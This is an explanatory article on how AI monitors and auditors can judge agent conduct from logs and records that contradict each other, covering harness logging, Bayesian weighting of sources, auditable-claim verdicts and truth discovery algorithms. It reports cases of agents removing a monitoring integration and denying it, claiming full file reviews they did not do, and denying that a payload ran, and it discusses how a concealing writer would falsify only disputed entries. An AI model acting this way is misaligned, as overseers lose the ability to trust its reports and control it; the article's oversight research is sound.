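# Can AI monitors reach reliable judgments from logs and records that contradict each other?

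## Agents, monitors and the ways their records disagree

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files, queries databases or sends messages, often over many steps and with little supervision. People who later want to know what an agent did usually weren't watching, so they depend on records of the run. These may include the agent's own closing summary, a log from the software that ran it, and entries in the databases, network gateways and operating systems it touched. These records often differ. Engineers and auditors used to do the work of comparing them, but companies now give a growing part of it to other AI models. How far anyone can trust the resulting judgments depends partly on the skill of the person or model comparing the records, and partly on what people or programs recorded.

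A model only produces text, and the *harness* turns that text into action. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between one model call and the next. This code parses the model's request to use a tool (a "tool call"), carries it out, formats the result, assembles the next prompt, condenses the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes the agent's memory. It usually also writes the log of the run.

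A *record* is any stored account of events, such as a log, a database entry or a written summary. Its *writer* is the party or program that produces it and could have written it differently. For example, the program that chooses which lines go into a log file is a writer, but the hard disk that stores the file is not.

A *monitor* reads records of an agent's conduct and judges them. It can be a few lines of fixed code that raise an alarm whenever a delete command reaches a live database, or a trained model that reads whole sessions. OpenAI has used its model GPT-5.4 to watch its own employees' coding agents, according to AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. It also monitors agents that outside developers build on its models. OpenAI's guide for those developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may finish before the monitor identifies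 a concern, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. When the monitor stops a run, developers should preserve the request identifiers, tool calls and application records, and have someone compare the agent's actions with the intended work. That person works from the same records the monitor had, and perhaps a few more.

*Ground truth* is what happened, whether or not any record shows it. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may end its session by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In a test environment, the evaluator can check the database. After a real incident, the database may have changed again, and even an intact reservation would not show who made it.

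### Who writes what

Agent logs are recorded either inside the agent's runtime or at its boundary with tools, networks and the operating system, according to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies. Inside the runtime, developers extend the harness with small pieces of code that run at set moments. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the harness emits an event for each prompt, tool call and reply, and a collector writes these events to the session log. At the boundary, software outside the runtime does the logging. A gateway between agents and external services can log every request that passes through it, and probes in the operating system can capture both the traffic with the model and the effects on files and processes.

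Logging inside the runtime captures which agent was doing what, and at which step of which task, but it covers only the components that someone has instrumented. Boundary logs cover more components but contain less context. For example, a database server can log a command and the account that sent it without recording the task behind it. Wang and colleagues found that most approaches log inside the runtime and only a few combine the two.

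A file's name is a poor guide to who wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) labelled passages in agent records by author: the agent, whose words the record quotes; the harness, which files tool output; or a party outside the harness. When a harness log contains a database's reply, such as "1 row deleted", the reader is seeing the harness's copy of that reply. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, only the harness wrote the record.

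Shah and Kathrotia argue that because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted, harness code should write each record and append it to a store that the agent cannot modify. For the same reason, *Agentic process evidence* places the log store and the signing key outside the tools that the agent can call. These measures protect the log from the agent, but not from a faulty or compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the store. Shah and Kathrotia put compromised harnesses and operators outside the scope of their design.

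### A missing set of rows

The following example is invented, and later sections use it again. A company keeps a *staging* database, where engineers try out changes, and a *production* database, which holds live customer data. One server hosts both. An engineer tells an agent to delete the test rows in staging. That evening a colleague notices a problem in production, and the company collects four records.

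| Record | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Closing summary | The agent | One delete, in staging |
| Harness log | The harness | One delete, in staging |
| Audit log | The database server | The delete in staging, and a second delete, in production, from a shared account |
| Backup comparison | A script that the company runs afterwards | Rows in the latest production backup that production no longer contains |

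Whether production rows were deleted and whether the agent deleted them are separate questions. The audit log and the backup comparison are both evidence about the deletion, but they are much weaker evidence about who was responsible. The backup comparison doesn't identify who made a change, and the audit log identifies only an account, which several people and programs use. The harness log is evidence about the agent's part, but only to the extent that it records everything the agent did. A monitor that confuses the two questions can wrongly treat the missing rows as proof that the agent deleted them, or treat a harness log that shows no deletion as proof that no rows are missing.

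### What counts as a contradiction

Two records contradict each other only if no history makes both true. A history is a complete sequence of events that the system could have gone through, given how it works. If *H*(*a*) and *H*(*b*) are the sets of histories in which records *a* and *b* are true, the records contradict each other exactly when the two sets have no member in common.

Digital forensics has a detailed version of this idea. James, Gladyshev and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Evidence using Formal Event Reconstruction*, model a system as a machine with a finite number of states. Each step consists of the state before, an event and the state after, and a history is a chain of steps in which each one starts in the state where the last one ended. A witness statement is a pattern that the chain must match, with a question mark wherever the witness saw nothing. A program then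 looks for chains that the machine can produce and that match the statement. If it finds none, the statement cannot be true of that machine.

In their example, Alice does not want to pay for an office printer's supplies and claims that she never prints. Bob says he saw her collecting printouts. The printer's job directory contains only two finished jobs, both Bob's. According to the manufacturer, the directory starts out empty, a new job goes into the first free slot, a finished job's slot becomes free but keeps the owner's name, and each user can have only one job waiting. If Bob had been the only user, all his jobs would have gone into the first slot. A job can reach the second slot only while another user's job is waiting in the first. So Alice did print, and one of Bob's later jobs overwrote her entry. When James and colleagues remove Alice's print events from the model, no sequence of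 events leads to the directory as the investigator found it.

They conclude that Alice must be lying, which goes a little further than the calculation supports. The calculation shows that Alice's statement, the state of the directory and the manufacturer's description cannot all be true, but she could be telling the truth if there was a third user or an error in the manual. Bob's statement, as they model it, rules out no history, so passing the test does not support it. Even simple real systems are hard to model in full because the number of states grows so fast. The definition remains useful where nobody can run the calculation, because a reader still knows to look for one history that fits everything.

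In the database example, such a history is easy to find. The agent deleted the test rows in staging, and an hour later an engineer or a scheduled clean-up script used the shared account to delete rows in production. All four records are then true, so the harness log and the audit log do not contradict each other, although they appear to. They would contradict each other only given a further fact, for example that nobody except the agent used the shared account that day. Because the harness log is supposed to hold every command the agent ran, the two logs could not then both be true.

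The same test resolves many apparent conflicts. Suppose the harness log puts the staging delete at 14:05 and the server's audit log puts it at 12:05. If the harness records local summer time in Berlin and the server records universal time, there was one delete and both entries are correct. Similarly, the harness log may show one delete and the audit log forty because the harness counts commands and the server counts rows. Bizer (2018), in the university course *Web Data Integration*, lists six reasons why data sources conflict, including different codings of the same value (as with the timestamps) and different definitions of the same concept (as with the delete counts).

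Retries are harder to spot. QuestDB's database documentation, *Delivery semantics*, explains how they arise. A client sends data, the server stores it, and the connection breaks before the confirmation gets back. The client cannot tell this apart from a failed delivery, so it sends the data again, and the server now holds two copies. If a harness retries a delete this way, it may log one call while the server logs two, and both logs are accurate. An operation identifier shared by both attempts would show that the second was a retry. A retry repeats the same command to the same destination, though, so it could explain a second delete in staging but not one in production.

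### Kinds of disagreement

Some differences survive all this. They need not be contradictions in the strict sense, but they leave the reader unsure which history took place.

The simplest kind of disagreement is a conflict of values, as when one record has 40 deleted rows and another has 400 for the same command, counted the same way. In *Data Fusion*, a tutorial on merging databases, Dong and Naumann reserve the word "contradiction" for this case, in which sources give different values for the same property of the same thing. If one source has a value and another has a blank, they call it uncertainty. Their usage is looser than the definition above because it also covers values that are merely out of date. In their example, two sources list a researcher at Google and three list the same researcher at "UW", a former affiliation. If each entry had a date, all five could be true.

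Omissions and additions are trickier because they look the same when two records are compared. If the audit log shows a production delete that the harness log lacks, the harness log may have omitted it, the audit log may have recorded an event that never occurred, or the delete may have been real but unrelated to this agent. The comparison alone doesn't show which record, if either, is wrong. Omissions do happen in practice, as Dai and colleagues found when records from a widely used harness lacked tool calls the model had made. A missing entry is evidence that an event didn't happen only if the record is *complete*, meaning that its writer entered every event of the relevant kind. A log that covers only staging commands won't show a production delete even if one occurred.

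Records can also agree on every event but differ on the order. Suppose an agent ran a delete and also checked which database it was connected to. The agent took care if it checked first, but it may have been discovering a mistake if it checked afterwards. A difference of a few seconds between clocks is enough to make the order unclear, and the agent logs in one replay study that Shah and Kathrotia cite had no timestamps.

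The remaining problem is identity, meaning whether two records concern the same thing or the same actor. *Data reconciliation and fusion methods*, a survey of the database literature, treats this as a separate problem that a system has to solve before it can work out which record is right. Identifying who deleted the production rows is a problem of this kind because the account was shared. The server recorded the account correctly, but a reader who fully trusts the audit log may still not know who was using it.

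### Why records go wrong

Most disagreement between records is probably not deliberate. Bizer's list of causes includes typing and measurement errors, missed updates and faulty matching of identities. In software, crashed processes, full buffers and lost messages can also cause it. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, chose stock prices and flight times because they believed such data to be fairly clean, but found many inconsistencies between sources, some of which had quite low accuracy.

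Other false records come from writers with an interest in the outcome. The agent is the most obvious example, since its summary describes its own work, but an engineer who used the same shared account or a vendor whose harness dropped a call also has an interest. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that removed a monitoring integration while migrating a program and then falsely told the user that it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A false denial does not prove intent to deceive, because harnesses condense an agent's history when it grows long, and an agent can sincerely deny a step that its history no longer contains. The difference matters when weighing records because accidental errors fall more or less anywhere in a log, whereas a writer with something to hide will falsify the disputed entry and leave the rest accurate. A good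 track record on routine entries is therefore weaker assurance than it looks.

Finally, outsiders can write into telemetry, the measurements and log lines that running systems produce. Shah and Kathrotia note that manipulated telemetry can steer the AI agents that manage IT systems.

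## When conflicting records can settle what happened

Records can settle a question only if a different answer would have produced different records. In the case of the missing production rows, the audit log and the harness log would be identical whether a colleague deleted the rows through the shared account or the agent deleted them and the harness failed to log the call. Even a careful reading of these logs can't show who deleted the rows.

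A claim is *recoverable* from a set of records if it is true in every history that fits the records, or false in every one. If it is true in some of those histories and false in others, it is *undecidable* on those records. For example, the same records can settle whether production lost rows but not who deleted them.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies this test to legal questions about agents. It starts with a bare log, which shows that an action occurred, when it occurred and whether the agent had permission. Such a log can show that an agent sent a message, but not whether protected data left the company, because it doesn't label the type of data or channel. It also can't show whether restricted information reached someone who should not have had it, because it doesn't link the agent's reading of the source to its later message. In both cases, two histories with different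 answers produce the same bare log, and adding the missing information makes the logs differ.

Often the records fit both answers but are more probable under one of them. The reader then has to weigh them.

### Weighing sources of known reliability

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, yes and no, and that the reader knows how reliable each source is. Bayes' rule gives the odds on yes after the reports come in:

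P(yes | reports) / P(no | reports) = [P(yes) / P(no)] × [P(reports | yes) / P(reports | no)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looked at the reports. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable these reports are if the answer is yes than if it is no.

If a source is right with probability *p* whether or not an event happened, its yes multiplies the odds that the event happened by *p*/(1 − *p*), and its no divides them by the same number. When sources err independently, the reader can multiply these factors or add their logarithms. Adding logarithms gives each source a vote with weight ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds that it is right. The weight is 0 for a source no better than a coin toss, 2.20 for one that is right 90% of the time, 4.60 for one that is right 99% of the time, and infinite for one that never errs.

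Suppose three sources are independent. Two of them, each right 90% of the time, report no, and the third, right 99% of the time, reports yes. If the answer is yes, the probability of these three reports is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If it is no, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081. With even prior odds, the odds on yes are 99 to 81, a probability of 0.55. The third report slightly outweighs the other two combined because it shifts the log-odds by ln 99 ≈ 4.60, while they shift it the other way by 2 ln 9 ≈ 4.39.

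That result is fragile. The probability of yes falls to 0.38 if either the third source is right 98% of the time instead of 99%, or the prior odds are 1 to 2 instead of even. Investigators rarely know a log's error rate to within one percentage point, so the sensible conclusion here is that the reports nearly cancel out.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) traces the weights to a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush, which shows that no voting rule is more accurate than this one when the sources' reliabilities are known. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) proves that this still holds when each source answers only some of the questions. Both results require the sources' errors to be independent. They don't apply if one log copies another, because counting both would count the same evidence twice.

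A single accuracy figure also describes a log poorly, because logs tend to err in one direction. If a log loses one event in ten but never records a false one, an entry proves that the event happened. A missing entry only divides the odds that the event happened by ten, because the entry would be missing one time in ten if the event had happened and every time if it had not. The reader therefore needs two likelihood ratios for each log, one for an entry and one for a missing entry.

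### When nobody knows which sources are reliable

Comparing sources with one another can't fully replace knowledge of their reliability. Suppose several sources answer many yes-or-no questions, and the reader knows neither the true answers nor the sources' accuracies. Any guess at both makes the full set of reports exactly as probable as the opposite guess, in which every true answer is reversed and every accuracy *p* becomes 1 − *p*. A report that was right under the first guess, with probability *p*, is wrong under the second, where a source with accuracy 1 − *p* is wrong with probability *p*. The same holds for reports that were wrong under the first guess. So if three logs almost always agree, their contents are equally likely whether all three are almost always right or all three are almost always wrong.

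Bonald and Combes describe this flip symmetry for questions on which yes and no are equally likely beforehand. They also find a second ambiguity when only two sources carry any information. If two such sources agree on 82% of questions, each may be right 90% of the time, or one may always be right and the other right 82% of the time. Both ambiguities disappear if at least three sources do better or worse than chance and the sources are on average right more often than wrong. How often each pair of sources agrees then determines each source's accuracy, and truth discovery algorithms use this.

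The second condition has to come from outside the data. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) relies on the same kind of premise, as it assumes nothing about the distribution of workers' reliability except a bias towards the right answer. Knowing that one answer is much more common, such as that few commands touch production, would also break the symmetry.

The assumption is easy to accept for ordinary software faults, because engineers would soon notice a log that was wrong more often than right. It is less safe when a writer may have falsified only the disputed entry.

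### What a few verified events can do

The other way to decide which source to trust is to establish some of the facts independently. In a hospital example from *Who's the Expert?* (2022), Dr. A reports that a patient has a certain condition and Dr. B reports that the patient doesn't. At least one of them is not an expert on the condition, but these reports don't show which. Dr. A also reports that a second patient doesn't have it, but a completely reliable source reports that this patient does, so Dr. A is not an expert. This doesn't prove that Dr. B is an expert, although an optimistic reader may assume so until there is evidence against it.

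In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) analyzed how much a few verified items help when most of the data may be false. The goal is to estimate something about the genuine data points, such as their average, when only a fraction of the points are genuine. The rest can be anything, including points that an adversary chose after seeing the genuine ones. If half the points are genuine, the false ones may have the same distribution, shifted by a large distance. The averages of the two groups are then equally good candidates, and no method can determine from the points alone which is correct.

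The reader can still produce a short list of candidate averages. If there are enough genuine points and their variance is at most σ² in every direction, Charikar and colleagues' algorithm returns a list whose length is proportional to 1/α, where α is the fraction of points that are genuine. With high probability, at least one candidate is within a constant multiple of σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true average. This works because false points that resemble the genuine ones can shift the estimate only a little, and the algorithm can separate those that differ a lot into their own clusters. When α is at least 0.51, the list needs only one candidate.

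A monitor can then use verified points to choose from the list. The number of points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so choosing among 1,000 candidates takes about three times as many points as choosing among ten. In some problems, a single verified point is enough.

This is encouraging for auditors, who can check a few events by hand but not all of them. But the verified points have to come from the same distribution as the genuine data. An auditor who confirms a hundred staging commands learns little about production commands if a writer would falsify only the production ones. The theorems also concern quantities estimated from many points, whereas an investigation may depend on a single event.

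### Sources that each know part of the answer

Singleton and Booth (2024), in *Truth-tracking with Non-expert Information Sources*, ask what a reader can learn when no source is fully reliable. In their main example, a doctor can tell whether a patient has at least one of two conditions, *p* and *q*, but not which. A technician can test only for *p*. Patient A has only *q*. The doctor finds that A has at least one condition and the technician's test rules out *p*, so A must have *q*. Patient B has both. The technician finds *p*, which is enough to explain the doctor's finding, so nobody can tell whether B also has *q*.

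Formally, a source's expertise divides the possible states into groups, and the source can tell two states apart only if they are in different groups. Sources report everything they consider possible, so a source without the relevant expertise may report both a statement and its negation. Two worlds produce the same reports exactly when, in every case, each source confuses the actual state with the same alternatives in both worlds. Singleton and Booth prove that some method can always find the answer to a question if and only if the answer never differs between worlds that produce the same reports. In a particular world, the reports settle whether a statement is true exactly when the sources, taken together, have expertise on a set of true statements that imply it or its negation.

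A monitor can sometimes settle what happened by combining records that are each incomplete. The database server distinguishes between accounts but not between the people using them. A sign-in record might show who was using the shared account, though not which commands they ran. If it shows that only one person or program was signed in when the production delete ran, the two records together identify who was responsible.

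Finding out how much a source knows can be harder than finding the facts. Singleton and Booth show that less knowledgeable sources are easier to assess, because each case reveals more of the possibilities they can't tell apart. If a source can distinguish every combination of ten yes-or-no facts, the reader would need 1,023 different cases to establish its full expertise.

In the formal model, the reader eventually receives every report that a source's expertise allows and no others. Under mild conditions, a successful method must be somewhat credulous. If a source has not yet reported something as possible, the method must presume that the source can rule it out, and drop that presumption if the report arrives later. With real logs, the report may never arrive, because the source may have crashed or left the entry out on purpose.

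### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

People investigating an agent may not know how accurate each log is, but they can usually find out who wrote it. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, base their method on knowing who wrote each record. They consider claims that every action of some kind met a stated policy. Before anyone examines the records, the auditor and the operator must agree on the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, which records are required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records must also be obtainable. A claim such as "our agent is safe" does not meet these requirements.

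The verdict is *contradicted* if the records show that an action covered by the claim violated the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every such action and each one followed the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao et al. then prove what these verdicts require, under an explicit model:

- The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may omit actions, but it never records an action it did not take.
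- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the holder of that account gave it.

A *world* is one history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

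The central lemma is that if two worlds have the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. Since the rule reads the same records, it gives the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true.

A single exception can disprove the claim that a policy was always followed. Suppose the policy requires a grant, meaning a recorded permission, for every action. The records show an action, but the complete, independent log of grants contains none that covers it. Under the model's assumptions, the action really happened and any grant covering it would be in the log, so the claim is false whatever else happened.

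Support is much harder to obtain. According to the coverage corollary, no sound rule can return "supported" if every world could gain another violating action without changing the independent records. The proof starts from a world where the claim is true and adds one violating action, which the audited party leaves out of its log. The claim is now false but the records are the same, so the lemma applies. An agent's own log can therefore never support such a claim by itself. Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature protects only the entries the log contains.

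The authorization corollary covers policies that require a person to approve each action and its details, such as an email's recipient. If the independent records don't show such an approval for some action, "supported" is again impossible, because there is a twin world with the same records in which no person approved those details. This happens when only the agent's own interface recorded the approval, or when the approval omits the recipient.

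These are necessary conditions only. Even a perfect gateway log is not enough if emails can bypass the gateway.

### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao et al. describe an invented case in which a firm uses an agent to summarize a folder of documents and email documents from it. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved a grant beforehand that covers the email and names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

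In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent, so the claim is undecidable.

State B adds all three logs for one email. The server logged a person's approval four seconds before the gateway logged the delivery, and the recipient and hash match. This email met the policy, but the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March in the same way to support the claim as a whole.

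In state C, someone used the agent's chat interface to confirm an email to a press address. The gateway delivered the email, but the server's log has no grant for it. If that log is complete, the email violated the policy, which contradicts the whole March claim even if other records are missing. The confirmation shows only that the interface logged an event under the user's account. The auditor can't conclude that the user did not intend to send the email.

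In State D, the agent's log lists no grant for an email, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. Whether the email was a violation is undecidable, because a grant may have existed even though none appears in the surviving records. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure.

In state E, the agent's log contains three emails with valid signatures, while the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. The fourth email is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it. The production delete in the database example is undecidable for the same reason.

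### How well the assumptions hold

Zhao et al. have not tested their method on real records, but evidence from elsewhere is relevant to its assumptions. Weakening an assumption only adds possible worlds, so undecidable claims remain undecidable, while verdicts of "supported" and "contradicted" may no longer hold.

Independent log writers sometimes lose events. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its services lacked a setting after a migration, so the audit log for its developer platform dropped events. A second fault had disrupted monitoring of the log, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in logging volume. It learned of the gap from a customer in February 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software caused the company to lose some of its customers' security log data over more than two weeks in September 2024.

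Heavy load can have the same effect. In *Ellipsis* (2022), researchers ran flight-control software for a quadcopter and recorded it with Linux Audit, the operating system's event recorder. Whenever the control task ran more than 100 times a second, Linux Audit's buffer overflowed and it lost events. The researchers' own recorder, Ellipsis, lost none in the same tests.

In all three cases the writer lost real events but did not invent false ones. A lost gateway entry can hide a violation and lead to a false "supported". A lost grant can make a permitted email look like a violation and lead to a false "contradicted". Zhao et al. guard against this by requiring complete records, but OpenAI's case shows that a log's operator may not know that it is incomplete, so a reader needs separate evidence that the log is complete. A reader who assumes that a writer never errs gives it infinite weight,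 so no other evidence can outweigh it. A writer that is right 99.9% of the time has a weight of 6.9, and four independent sources that are each right 90% of the time would together outweigh it if they disagreed with it.

The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is even weaker. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and used tool-call records to check which files each agent had read. A file counted as read if the agent had read a single distinctive line of it. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a full review.

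The agents made these false claims in their own reports, and the tool-call records showed that they were false. The assumption is therefore more plausible for a log that the harness writes than for a summary that the agent writes. It is also more plausible when the policy forbids something, because an agent that invented a violation would only incriminate itself. If the policy requires work, such as reading every file or running every test, the agent can gain by claiming work it didn't do, so those claims need an independent record that the work took place.

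It is less clear how often agents invent actions in everyday use. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 real coding sessions. It found that an agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven, and that a model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the action log. The researchers also had a model judge whether the log supported each claim in the reports, but the model found claims supported far more often than a human rater did, so they drew no conclusion about invented actions.

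False denials are easier to document. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes 62 trials in which agents' commands set off a test payload. Of the 13 final reports that mentioned the security problem, three denied that the payload had run, but independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs in those trials. Zhao et al.'s model already covers such denials, because they conceal an action rather than invent one.

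The last assumption is that a verdict has to be certain. A Bayesian would object that two versions of events can fit the same records without being equally probable. Suppose ten people and programs, including the agent, were equally likely to have used the shared account for the production delete, so the prior odds that the agent did it are 1 to 9. The harness log shows no such delete, as expected if the agent was not responsible. If the agent was responsible, the harness must have failed to log the call. Suppose past checks found that this happens with 2% of calls. The odds then fall to 1 to 450, or a probability of about 0.2%. The strict rule still returns "undecidable", which discards useful information.

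The 2% rate covers only accidental losses, but a party that wants to hide a delete will omit the entry deliberately. If the harness would certainly omit this entry, it is equally likely to be missing whether or not the agent is responsible, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the agent is responsible stays at 10%. If there is a 20% chance of such concealment when the agent is responsible, and entries are otherwise lost at the 2% rate, the probability is about 2.3%. The strict rule is reasonable when nobody can estimate the chance of concealment, because it avoids relying on a number that the audited party could influence. When there is a defensible estimate, a probability is more informative than "undecidable", provided the auditor also shows how much it depends on the estimate. Whether 2.3% is low enough to clear the agent depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

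## Truth discovery algorithms

To weigh reports by Bayes' rule, investigators need each source's accuracy, which they seldom know. Truth discovery algorithms estimate it from the reports while also estimating which reports are true. Database researchers built most of these algorithms to resolve disagreements between websites about book authors, stock prices or flight times. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the circular principle behind all of them. A source that often gives true information gets a high weight, and information that high-weight sources support counts as true. An algorithm starts with a guess, then updates the source weights and the information it counts as true in turn until its estimates stop changing.

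### Majority voting

The simplest method accepts the answer that the most sources give. It works well when sources are independent and similarly reliable. If five such sources are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. The method works badly when some sources are much more reliable than others. If one source is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, less often than the best source alone.

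Voting also cannot return a minority answer, no matter how reliable its source is. The survey gives an example in which three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two sources list Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya, and source 2 lists it as Hawaii. In the survey's table, voting returns Kenya, while truth discovery returns Hawaii.

The six birthplaces alone can't produce that result, however. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other on three birthplaces, and each agrees with source 1 on one and with neither source on two. An algorithm that used only these agreements to prefer source 2's Hawaii to the majority's Kenya would also have to prefer source 3's Maryland to the majority's Virginia for George Washington, which is wrong. Source 2's higher weight would have to come from its answers to other questions.

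### Why three sources can be enough

Without an answer key, a reader can still see how often the sources agree, and for yes-or-no questions that may be enough. If each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1, the product of two sources' answers to the same question is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ.

Now let *p* be a source's accuracy and *b* = 2*p* − 1, so that *b* is 1 for a source that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, a source's average score is *b*. Two answers agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so the product of the answers equals the product of the scores. If the sources err independently, and each is as accurate when the truth is yes as when it is no, then over many questions

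average product of sources 1 and 2 = *b*₁ × *b*₂

Suppose three sources have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which the reader doesn't know. Their *b* values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the average products are 0.48 for sources 1 and 2, 0.32 for sources 1 and 3, and 0.24 for sources 2 and 3. The reader can measure these three numbers and calculate

*b*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

which means an accuracy of 0.9. The same formula with the products rearranged gives the other two accuracies.

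Two sources are not enough because they provide only one equation for two unknowns. Even with three, the square root can be positive or negative because of the flip symmetry, so the reader must assume that the sources are better than chance on average. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) make that assumption and use the calculation to combine programs that label training data. With more than three sources, they repeat the calculation for every suitable group of three and take the mean or median of the results.

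The calculation needs a lot of questions. With only 100, the third product has a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily come out at 0.34 or 0.14 instead of 0.24. The first source's estimated accuracy would then be 0.84 or an impossible 1.02. With 10,000 questions, a deviation of one standard error moves the estimated accuracy by only about 0.01.

The formula also fails badly if the errors are not independent. Suppose source 3 copies source 2, which is right 80% of the time. The three products are then 0.48, 0.48 and 1. The formula gives source 2 an accuracy of 100%, because its copy always agrees with it, and lowers source 1 from 90% to 74%.

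### Dawid and Skene's method

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Its model gives each source a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy. The table contains the probability that the source reports answer *l* when the true answer is *k*, for every *k* and *l*. This suits logs, which tend to err in one direction.

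The method looks for the error rates that make the observed reports most probable. It alternates between two steps, which give the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm its name:

1. In the expectation step, the current error rates count as correct. For each question, the algorithm multiplies the general frequency of answer *k* by the probability that each source would report what it did if *k* were true. It does this for every possible *k* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
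2. In the maximization step, the algorithm recalculates the error rates from these probabilities. The new rate for reporting *l* when the truth is *k* is the total probability of *k* over the questions where the source said *l*, divided by the total probability of *k* over all the questions it answered. The general frequency of *k* becomes its average probability.

The following table is small enough to work through by hand. Five sources answer six questions, and the last column shows the majority answer.

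| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each source is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. The starting guess for each question is the majority answer.

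In round one, A and B each match the majority on five of six questions, so the odds that each is right are 5 to 1. C, D and E each match it on four of six, which gives odds of 2 to 1. On question 6, A and B answer no, and their combined odds are 5 × 5 = 25. C, D and E answer yes, and theirs are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The probability of no is 25/33, or 76%, so the algorithm has already overturned a three-to-two majority. The majority answers to questions 3, 4 and 5 each have a probability of 93%, and those to questions 1 and 2 each have 99.5%.

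The second round sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave, which is 92% for A and B and 55% for C, D and E. These accuracies raise the probability of "no" on question 6 to 98.7%. Further rounds push the accuracies of A and B towards 100% and those of the other three towards 50%.

Six questions are too few to justify such confidence. The algorithm rates A and B as perfect because they never disagree with each other, and the answers to questions 3 to 5 depend mostly on them.

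Each round of the EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", makes the reports at least as probable under its estimates as before. But the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby without being the best overall, so the starting guess matters. A version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts each source's accuracy at a random value between 0.5 and 1, which assumes that sources do better than chance. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two sources, both language models that classified code comments. It started from 400 examples labelled by people, which provided information that agreement between two sources can't.

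### TruthFinder and CRH

TruthFinder, from 2008, uses a simpler score than a full likelihood. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, set out its steps:

1. Give every source the same reliability *T*, for example 0.8.
2. For each claimed value, add up −ln(1 − *T*) over the sources that support it. If sources err independently, multiplying their values of 1 − *T* gives the chance that all of them are wrong, and a higher sum means a smaller chance.
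3. Add part of the score of similar values. A source that lists two of a book's three authors partly supports the source that lists all three.
4. Convert the total σ into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−γσ)). The damping factor γ reduces the effect of sources that are not really independent.
5. Set each source's reliability to the average confidence of its values, and go back to step 2.

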